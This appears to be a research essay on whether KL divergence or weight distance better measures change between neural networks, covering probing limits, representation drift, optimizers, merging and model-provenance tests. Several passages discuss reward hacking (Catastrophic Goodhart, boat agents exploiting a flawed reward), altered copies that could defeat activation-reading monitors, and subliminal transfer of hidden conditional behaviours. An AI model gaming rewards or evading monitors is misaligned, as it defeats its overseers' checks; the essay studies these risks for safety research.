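Suppose an altered copy of a classifier matches the original on all but one input in a million, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. If the original is certain of its answer to that input, the copy gives the same answer a probability of about one in 22,000. Yet the mean KL is only 0.00001 nats, a hundredth of what BF16 rounding alone can add at each token of a language model.

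Random probing will probably miss a change that affects one input in a million. If the outputs diverge by 10 nats on each affected input, the true mean divergence is 0.00001 nats. A set of 10,000 random inputs has a 1 percent chance of including an affected one. The estimated mean is usually zero, but if the set does include an affected input, the estimate is at least 0.001 nats, a hundred times the true mean. If none of the 10,000 inputs shows a difference, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the change affects fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. At 10 nats each, those inputs could add 0.003 nats to the mean. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million random inputs.

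Even on a single input, a divergence can be small when the probability of a rare output has changed a lot. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, reverse KL is 0.006 nats and forward KL is 0.001. A service that sends a million responses a day would go from about one harmful response a day to about a thousand.

Averaging the predictions before measuring the divergence can hide even more. *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) compares networks with different architectures by averaging each network's predictions over a test set and then taking the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two averages. If one network labels cats and dogs correctly and another always swaps the two labels, their averages over a test set with equal numbers of each animal are identical, so the divergence is zero.

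One remedy is to report the largest divergence on any probe input, or a high percentile, alongside the mean, though this doesn't cover inputs outside the probe set. One can also measure the worst case among outputs by taking the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output. But this measure can be large even when hardly anyone would notice the change. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9 nats, although the token is still very unlikely to appear.

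Another remedy is to deliberately test inputs where a change would do harm. If we know how often a rare kind of input occurs, we can include many examples of it in the probe set and give each one less weight when we compute the mean divergence. This gives the same mean on average, with much less noise. We can also report the divergence on these inputs separately.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated how much targeted sampling reduces the number of samples needed in a related problem. An automated judge overrates a few rare outputs, and experts need to find and correct these errors before a model trains on the judge's scores. Suppose there are 100 such outputs, together making up 0.1 percent of what the model writes. A set of 70,000 ordinary samples would miss about half of them. The paper's theorem guarantees that about 1,500 samples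 from a targeted distribution include all 100 with 95 percent probability, provided the judge's scores influence training strongly enough.

In that method, the flawed judge's scores help to locate the outputs at risk, because those outputs get high scores. A comparison of two models has no similar signal to locate the inputs on which an altered model behaves differently, so the choice of targets depends on someone's guess about what could have gone wrong.

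### Nearly equal outputs from unrelated representations

Even a tiny KL divergence on every possible input would not determine how the two models compute their outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for the last representation before the softmax. In most classifiers and language models, the network turns an input x into a vector f(x), and each label or token y has its own vector g(y). The logit of y is the dot product f(x)ᵀg(y).

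If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's f(x) into the other's. The two representations can differ by a change of basis, like those inside an attention head, but linear formulas can read the same information from both. If a linear formula can tell the colour of a bird from f(x) in the first model, another can do so in the second.

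Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. For any positive KL, however small, there are two models at least that close whose representations no linear map can match. Their construction works as follows:

- Give every label a vector g(y) of the same length ρ, and place each f(x) closest in direction to the vector of its most likely label.
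- Make a second model by shuffling the label vectors, so that "truck" gets the direction that "horse" had, and so on.
- Move each f(x) so that it makes the same angle with its label's new vector as it made with the old one.
- Increase ρ, which multiplies all the logits and makes both models more certain of their answers.

Both models give most of the probability to the same label for every input. The shuffle changes which labels come second and third, but as ρ grows, those labels' probabilities and the KL divergence both shrink towards zero. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The average canonical correlation between the two representations, which ranges from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a linear map connects them), never exceeded 0.001.

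KL divergence can be small even when two models disagree strongly about the unlikely labels. Suppose that, for the same image, one model gives "cat" a logit of 0, "dog" −9 and "truck" −27, while another gives "cat" 0, "dog" −27 and "truck" −9. Both assign "cat" more than 99.98 percent of the probability, and the KL divergence between them is 0.002 nats, even though the first model gives "dog" a far higher probability than "truck" and the second does the reverse.

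The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not show that training produces them. The same paper gives an example of two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. One places trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other places them between automobiles and horses. The two have almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them is about 1.1 nats, so their outputs are not nearly equal. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which left little room to separate ten classes. On simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

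### Measuring distance on the logits

A reply to this result is to measure outputs differently. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the distance between two models is the root-mean-square length of the difference between their logit vectors, after shifting each vector so that its entries average zero. In the example with three labels, the logits of "dog" and "truck" each differ by 18, which makes the distance about 25. With m as the dimension of the representation, the paper proves that

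average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (m·μ)

where μ measures how much the first model's logits vary, across inputs, in the direction where they vary least among the m that the representation controls. A small enough logit distance therefore guarantees that a linear map nearly connects the two representations.

KL gives a similar guarantee, but one too weak to be useful in practice. If neither model ever assigns a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/150,000, so this factor is at least 85 million. For the bound to be as low as 1, the KL would have to be about 0.00000001 nats, far below the rounding noise in BF16. The paper also shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

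The practical test used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher could classify birds in pictures, and a linear classifier could use the teacher's representation to identify one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Guessing the attribute would be right about 3 percent of the time.

| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
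|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL named the birds slightly better than its teacher but lost nearly all the information about the birds' attributes. This is good evidence that KL is a poor training objective for passing on a representation, but weaker evidence about KL as a measure, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the student trained on KL did. The three students therefore don't show what happens to representations when KL is equally small.

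The paper acknowledges that logit distance has a weakness too. It gives full weight to labels to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, and the teacher's logits for those labels may be mostly noise. The paper's guarantees cover only the last representation, and its experiments did not include language models.

### Changing a network's representations while holding its outputs still

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) found that an altered copy of a network can lose the original's representations even if neither its weights nor its outputs move far. Their method, HNC, searches for networks that behave much like the original but differ inside.

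HNC defines mismatch as half the average squared difference between the copy's logits and the original's on a set of probe inputs. For a small step δ from the original weights, the mismatch is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of the mismatch's second derivatives. The Fisher approximation to KL has the same form. Directions in which H is close to zero are flat, so small steps along them hardly change the logits.

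The search takes a small step in a flat direction, then a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the mismatch to undo whatever change in the outputs has crept in. If the mismatch still exceeds a threshold, the program recomputes H, because the flat directions at the new weights may differ from those at the start. By repeating these steps, HNC can travel much further than the approximation alone would allow. To steer towards some goal, such as making the representations as different as possible, it multiplies the gradient g of that goal by a damped inverse:

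step direction = (I + H/μ)⁻¹ g

This leaves the flat parts of g almost unchanged and shrinks the parts that would alter the outputs.

Huang and colleagues applied HNC to a vision transformer with 22 million weights that labels ImageNet photographs. They held its logits nearly fixed on 512 photographs of places. With 1,000 classes, there are 512,000 such logits, so at least 97 percent of the independent directions in weight space leave all of them unchanged to first order. They used this freedom to make the copy's layers less similar to the original's, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 if the distances between images follow the same pattern in both representations, apart from overall scale, and falls towards 0 as the patterns become unrelated.

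By the end, the weights had moved by 1.3 percent of their length, and accuracy on ImageNet had fallen by less than one percentage point. Yet the copy's representations were less similar to the original's than were those of seven separately trained models with other architectures, sizes or training data, and even those of an untrained network with random weights. The similarity also fell on images that the search had not used, and a different measure, based on which images are nearest neighbours, fell too. The pairs of images closest together in the copy still resembled each other in content and colour, but no longer in layout.

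In this case, someone who checked both the distance between weights and the divergence between outputs would have concluded that little had changed, even though a monitoring tool built to read the original's activations could have stopped working on the copy.

The experiment has two limits. HNC is designed to find unusual networks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reaches only a narrow subset of the possible solutions. The experiment also shows a close match in outputs only on the 512 probe images. The two networks' nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show that they give the same answers there, just as a quantized model can have nearly the same accuracy as the original even though some of its answers have flipped.

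Their experiments with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, show why hidden differences can matter. Each network had 64 units and had to remember the last signal it received on each of three channels. The original network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable state that did not change until a new signal arrived. HNC found networks that did the task in other ways with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. In one, the internal state kept drifting when no signal arrived, but mostly in directions that did not affect the output.

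One altered network recovered less well from disturbances to its internal state, and another began to lose its memories when it had to hold them for longer than usual. A divergence measured on ordinary sequences would have missed both faults, and measuring it on longer sequences would have revealed only the second.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. When Sirikova and Chan removed the smallest 40 percent of the weights from several vision networks, the accuracy of the vision transformers fell sharply, even though the CKA between their representations and those of the originals stayed above 0.7. Comparing representations can therefore supplement comparing outputs but can't replace it.

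### When the score has no upper limit

Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee for a score that has no fixed maximum, and reward models used in training often produce such scores.

Suppose that under the original model, the chance of a response with a reward above t is 1/t³. For some large t, a new model raises this chance to 10/t but keeps the relative probabilities the same among the responses on each side of the threshold. Responses above t then contribute more than 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the reverse KL of this change with that of the same change when the original chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ. The last column uses another divergence, explained below.

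| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, 1/t³ tail | KL, e⁻ᵗ tail | Order-2 Rényi divergence, 1/t³ tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new chance, 10/t, times the logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old one. For the 1/t³ tail, that logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero. The KL approaches 10 for the e⁻ᵗ tail, because the logarithm there grows in proportion to t.

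In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit, some model reaches the target within the limit. A reward is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The proof also covers language models, because one can raise the probability of whole responses based only on their reward.

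The result becomes a problem when the extreme rewards are mistakes. The reward equals a response's true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the quality is not, a model can have an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original and no improvement in true quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and the possible quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

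Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with one of them. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would create a divergence of 13.35 nats, yet this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests the extreme case is not a danger for those reward models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

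Training still exploits errors in reward models, as in the chat model whose reward kept rising while its benchmark results got worse. Since the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. Whatever makes a response score too high may also make it worse. If so, a KL limit may not be enough even without heavy tails.

A direct solution is to cap the reward, which makes Pinsker's inequality apply again. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can introduce its own error. If a stock-trading agent's reward is capped at some level of profit or loss, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

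Others replace KL with a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(p||q) = log( Σ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p − q)²/q. In the last column of the table, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4 while KL falls almost to zero, so a limit on the order-2 divergence would block the exploit.

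*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) contains two inequalities that explain the contrast. The one for KL needs the average of e^reward under the original model to be finite, which it isn't for a heavy-tailed reward. The one for chi-squared needs only the average squared reward:

average reward under p ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average squared reward under q)

For the 1/t³ tail, the average reward is 1.5 and the average squared reward is 3. If χ² is at most 1, the new average can't exceed 2.45.

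Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved a similar limit for Rényi divergence and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking of responses the same. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With a KL penalty, the scores rose at first and then collapsed as the language model moved away from the original. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. But all the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

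Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend chi-squared, but they use it to compare the situations two policies reach as well as the actions they take. Small changes in steering at each moment can put a car somewhere entirely different. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, this kind of penalty gave better results on the true objective than the usual penalty on actions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for chi-squared when a model learns directly from human preferences.

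These results count against KL, not against comparing outputs in general, since the proposed replacements also compare probabilities. But the replacements share a drawback with worst-case measures. The more weight a divergence gives to large probability ratios, the more it reacts to outputs that were very unlikely and still are.

### Large divergence with the same substance

KL treats every distinct text as a separate outcome, so "42" and "The answer is 42" are as different to it as "42" and "17". The chain rule separates the two kinds of change:

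KL between responses = KL between answers + average KL between wordings of the same answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Whichever answer it gives, it states the answer alone in 99 percent of responses and in a full sentence in the other 1 percent. The table uses forward KL to compare three altered copies.

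| Change | KL between responses | KL between answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences in 99% of responses | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers now 19% and 1% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Correct answer now 50%, wrong answers 25% each | 0.19 | 0.19 | −30 points |

The new format produces more than twenty times as much divergence as the loss of accuracy does. KL between answers is unaffected by the format, but it is almost the same for the other two changes, even though only the third reduces accuracy. Accuracy doesn't reflect the second change, which would matter if one of the wrong answers were dangerous.

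The wording term is sometimes zero. Kwa and colleagues construct their high-reward models by changing only how often each reward occurs, so the responses with a given reward keep their relative probabilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified account of reinforcement learning, in which the KL between whole answers equals the KL between the strategies behind them. Neither result shows that ordinary training leaves wording unchanged.

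Qamar and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B whose outputs diverged a good deal from the original's, while its accuracy barely changed. Some of its answers had flipped, so part of the change was real, but the test doesn't show how much of the divergence came from wording.

One can measure the answer term directly by drawing many responses from each model, grouping them by final answer and comparing how often each answer appears. This is easy for a maths problem. For open-ended questions, a person or another model has to judge which responses mean the same thing, and mistakes in that judgement add error to the measurement. Whoever chooses the groups also decides in advance which differences count as substance. If a medical model stops mentioning side effects but recommends the same drug, grouping by drug would hide the change.

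Measures of task success can miss differences between outputs. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with three optimizers each to forecast how much the prices of US stocks would move the next day. Because the networks output numbers rather than probabilities, the researchers measured the root-mean-square difference between forecasts instead of KL. When networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, their forecasts differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent.

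The networks had nearly the same forecast error. Portfolios chosen using their forecasts also had similar returns relative to risk before trading costs. But the amount of trading differed by up to 58 percent, which would matter to an investor who pays for each trade.

Cortesi and colleagues also provide a useful baseline, which is how far the forecasts move when the training is repeated. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimizer moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as repeating the training with either optimizer did. The same baseline would help with KL, because a divergence no larger than that between two runs of the same training recipe is weak evidence that a particular alteration had any effect.

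In two experiments, Huang and colleagues used HNC to increase the KL between an agent's original and altered actions while keeping its reward about the same. The result was harmless in one experiment and harmful in the other. In the harmless case, a simulated fly had to find the source of a smell carried by the wind. The altered fly followed the edge of the plume instead of flying into it, and found the source just as reliably. It did better than the original when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction.

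In the other task, a boat race on a small grid, agents had learned to circle a track. HNC preserved a flawed reward that gives 3 points each time the agent enters a marked tile in the clockwise direction. Three of the ten altered agents ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earned the points without any progress round the track. These three also had the highest KL from their originals. The change showed up in KL but not in the flawed reward, though telling this exploit from the fly's harmless new strategy required looking at the agents' routes.

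## When is the distance between weights still the better measure?

A small enough change in weights limits how far the outputs can move on every input of a given size, while a small divergence on the probe inputs guarantees nothing about other inputs. But networks with distant weights may still compute the same function, so the distance between weights gives an upper bound on the change in outputs rather than an estimate of it.

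### How far can the outputs move?

At a positive input, the two-weight network's score is a·w·x. For a product like this, Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, show that the relative change is at most

(1 + |Δw|/|w|)(1 + |Δa|/|a|) − 1

The formula uses relative changes, which removes one of the faults of plain distance. Lowering a by 0.01 changes it by 1 percent at (1, 1) and by 100 percent at (100, 0.01), and the score falls by the same percentage in each case. But for the move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), the formula allows the score to change by 19,800 percent, when it actually stays the same.

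In a deeper network, each layer's weight matrix Wₖ takes the place of a single weight, and its spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, takes the place of the absolute value. Suppose the network has no biases and its activation function maps zero to zero and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never moves two inputs further apart. ReLU and tanh both qualify. Write rₖ = ‖ΔWₖ‖/‖Wₖ‖ for the relative change of layer k, and P for the product of all the layers' norms and the length of the input. P is the largest output that the norms allow. The bound, which Bernstein, Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Gradient Descent*, state for ReLU networks, is

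‖change in output‖ ≤ P · [ (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1 ]

The proof tracks the change through the layers. Let d be the size of the change in a layer's input, as a fraction of the largest input the norms allow there. The altered matrix multiplies d by at most 1 + r, and the alteration itself adds at most r. The fraction at the next layer is therefore at most (1 + r)d + r, so 1 + d grows by a factor of at most 1 + r at each layer.

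If every layer changes by 1 percent, the output of a three-layer network can move by at most 3 percent of P. With a hundred layers the limit is 170 percent. For the limit to stay at 3 percent with a hundred layers, each layer could change by only about 0.03 percent.

If no logit moves by more than m, the KL divergence is at most m²/2. Bernstein and colleagues give this bound with a third-order error term, which Hoeffding's lemma removes. If P is 10, no logit of the three-layer network can move by more than 0.30, so the KL divergence is at most 0.046 nats on any input of that length. For the hundred-layer network, the bound is 145 nats, which is too loose to be of much use.

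The bound is also weak when P is much larger than the actual output, which can happen. If the actual output is a tenth of P, a change of 3 percent of P is 30 percent of the output. The 2020 paper has a version relative to the actual output, but it multiplies the bound by at least κ²ᴸ. Each matrix has a ratio between the most and the least it stretches a vector, and κ is the largest of these ratios. With κ = 10 and three layers, the factor is at least a million. Neither version covers attention, so neither gives a guarantee for a language model.

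The bound's growth with depth does match experiment. Bernstein and colleagues trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to read handwritten digits, then moved every layer along its gradient by a set fraction of its length. The loss and the gradient changed roughly exponentially with that fraction in the 16-layer network, and much more gently in the 2-layer network.

The optimizer Fromage changes every layer by the same relative amount at each step. A change of 1 percent worked best on all four benchmarks tested, whereas the best learning rate for ordinary gradient descent varied by a factor of 100. So relative change per layer carries over between benchmarks better than raw distance does. However, Fromage didn't always train better. On a small transformer, it reached a training perplexity of 66, worse than Adam's 37.

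### Why the norm matters

A matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called a singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The Euclidean length of the matrix, also called its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Suppose two changes to a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs both have Euclidean length 1. If the first acts along a single direction, it can move the layer's output by the full length of the input. If the second is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, it moves the output by only 1/√1000, or about 3 percent, of the input's length. Euclidean distance is the same for both changes, but the spectral norm is 1 for the first and about 0.03 for the second.

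The worst case matters in training, even though the two changes have the same average effect on an input in a random direction. The gradient of a layer's weights is built from the activations entering that layer, so a training step acts most strongly along directions that real inputs use.

### Muon and the spectral norm

The choice of norm also determines the best training step for a weight matrix, meaning the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, within a given limit. As *Mousse* (2026) explains, a limit on Euclidean length gives ordinary gradient descent. A limit on the largest change to any single weight gives a step that moves every weight by the same amount, which is close to what Adam does. A limit on the spectral norm gives a step that keeps the gradient's singular vectors but makes all the singular values equal.

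If G has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, a Euclidean step of length 1 moves 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.00995 along the three directions, so nearly all the movement is along the first. A step with a spectral norm of 1 moves by 1 along each. The spectral norm limits only the largest movement, so the step can move fully along the other two directions without moving less along the first.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces this idea in neural networks to 2015. It became popular with Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon averages recent gradients, then makes the singular values of the average roughly equal by repeated matrix multiplication, because the exact calculation is slow. This is another way to correct the fault in Euclidean distance, and it doesn't use the output distribution.

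Shampoo and SOAP are the closest rivals among methods linked to the Fisher matrix. Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, two small matrices that it uses in place of the full matrix of gradient products, much as K-FAC does with its own small matrices. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates defined by these averages. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares the methods on language models of three sizes. The last two columns show results for the largest model relative to AdamW, the standard version of Adam.

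| Optimizer | Loss, 124M | Loss, 350M | Loss, 760M | Memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Muon accounts for most of the improvement over AdamW and needs a fraction of the computing resources SOAP does. The pattern holds in much larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. Both methods beat AdamW on training loss, with an improved SOAP slightly ahead of Muon. Test results were more mixed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with a doubled batch size averaged 63.5 percent on coding against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 against 84.0 on maths. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Muon needs about half as much computation as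 AdamW to pretrain models with billions of parameters, and that the developers of Kimi K2 used it.

SOAP's small lead isn't evidence for KL, because Shampoo's averages come from gradients on the training labels and so resemble the empirical Fisher, not the true one. (The KL in the name of the improved version, KL-SOAP, concerns the estimate of the gradients' covariance, not the model's outputs.) Shampoo is also closely related to the spectral norm approach. If it uses only the current gradient instead of a running average, its step is exactly the one that the spectral norm gives. A fairer test of KL would use the true Fisher matrix. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) cites experiments on small language models in which a full Gauss-Newton method, which is equivalent for softmax outputs, optimized very well. That method requires too much computation for large models.

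Muon's speed doesn't prove that the spectral norm is the right distance. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) describes the spectral norm as the prevailing explanation for that speed, but also cites work attributing it to how Muon balances its steps between directions of high and low curvature. K-FAC turned out to work for reasons other than its theory, and the same could be true of Muon. A norm that is useful for choosing steps may also be a poor summary of the finished change, as the spectral norm was on ParityMNIST.

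### Merging models from a shared start

Engineers can combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, or by adding each model's change in weights to the original. The combined model takes no more compute to run than one of the models that went into it. Engineers can't tell from output divergence whether this will work. The networks (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have a divergence of zero, but averaging their weights gives a network that computes a very different function from either.

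Merging works when the models start from the same weights and stay close to them. The Jacobian is then nearly the same at all of their weights, so averaging the weights roughly averages the scores. Suppose two copies of the network (1, 1) move to (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Each gives a score of 3.3 at x = 3, and their average, (1.05, 1.05), gives 3.31. If the copies move to (11, 1) and (1, 11) instead, each gives 33 but their average gives 108.

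A similar argument explains why adding weight changes can combine skills. If two copies of a model each take one step of gradient descent from the same weights, on losses L₁ and L₂, their changes are −η∇L₁ and −η∇L₂. The sum is −η∇(L₁ + L₂), exactly the step a single model would take if it trained on both tasks at once. After many steps the match is only approximate, because each copy computes its later gradients at a different point. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, develops this view of weight changes as approximate gradients and uses it to explain the successes and limits of merging.

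Merging can also fail when both copies stay close to the starting weights. If one task raises a score from 3 to 3.3 and the other lowers it to 2.7, the average is 3 and both changes are lost. Crisostomi found that the weight changes have low rank in each layer, and developed a merging method that reduces this interference by separating the directions the tasks use. Models from different random starts need alignment before averaging them is useful.

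### Was one model derived from another?

Developers who publish a model's weights often attach licence terms, and may want to know whether someone else's model is a modified copy. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that the two models began from independently chosen random weights. They tried several tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. The table shows eight comparisons with Llama 2. A more negative logarithm means a smaller Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' next-token distributions.

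| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Log of JS divergence | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.16 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

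The model whose outputs are closest to Llama 2's is Llama 1, which is not related to it in this sense. No threshold on the divergence separates related pairs from unrelated ones. The test on the weights separates them completely, identifying all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It still clearly linked Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training.

The test uses a parameter symmetry. For each layer, it pairs the hidden units of one model with the most similar units of the other. Further training leaves units in their original order, so if one model is derived from the other, each unit pairs with the unit in the same position. If the models started independently, every pairing is equally likely, because nothing distinguishes one order of units from another. The test therefore gives an exact p-value without assumptions about the training data.

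Raw Euclidean distance is less dependable. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some derived models were further from their originals than unrelated models were. Distance became reliable once they compared it with the distances measured after randomly reordering one model's units. A derived model is much closer to its original with its units in their actual order than in any other order, however far it has moved.

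Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after training, which defeats this test without changing the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In Llama models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, which it computes from the layer's input with two separate sets of weights. Anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both sets in the same way. The second test pairs the two models' units once with each set of weights and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree if one model was derived from the other, however its units were shuffled, and are unrelated if the models are independent.

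The second test again separated all the related pairs from the others. It still detected the link after the researchers replaced a layer with one twice as wide, which they had trained from scratch to imitate the original. It also works between architectures, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used by Meta to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But it compares activations on sample text, so it isn't a pure comparison of weights. No one has proved that its p-values are valid, and nobody can list every transformation that might evade it.

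Both tests detect shared starting weights, not copied behaviour. If a developer trains a new network from random weights to imitate another model's answers, the tests correctly classify the two as independent. Detecting that kind of copying requires comparing outputs.

### Subliminal learning

Shared weights can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, but only if it and the teacher came from the same base model.

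The Fisher formula shows why a shared start would help. Let θ₀ be the weights both models start from, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after a small change. On the number sequences, the KL divergence from teacher to student is about

½ (θ₀ + δ − θ)ᵀ F (θ₀ + δ − θ)

where θ is the student's weights and F is the Fisher matrix on those sequences. At θ = θ₀, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student by ηFδ. Its component along the teacher's own change is proportional to δᵀFδ, which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any data moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, then to first order the student's step can't make it worse at the trait, and usually makes it better. Between models with unrelated weights, the argument has nothing to work with.

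The argument covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) covers a whole training run of a small digit classifier. The student imitated only the extra outputs, which didn't represent any digit, but still picked up the teacher's ability. The gradient for imitation and the gradient for the trait stayed weakly but consistently aligned.

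A student can pick up conditional behaviors and skills this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's number sequences, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 percent after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

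Later work has overturned the claim that a shared start is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students from two families of small models on number sequences. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of successful runs and the median rise in probability, in percentage points, for those runs only. "Data" means the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and the choice of data for OLMo.

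| Teacher and student share | Pythia successes | Pythia rise | OLMo successes | OLMo rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

All eight rates are well above chance. Sharing the whole base model, so that fine-tuning starts from identical weights, makes the effect far stronger in both families. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining strengthens it in Pythia but not in OLMo.

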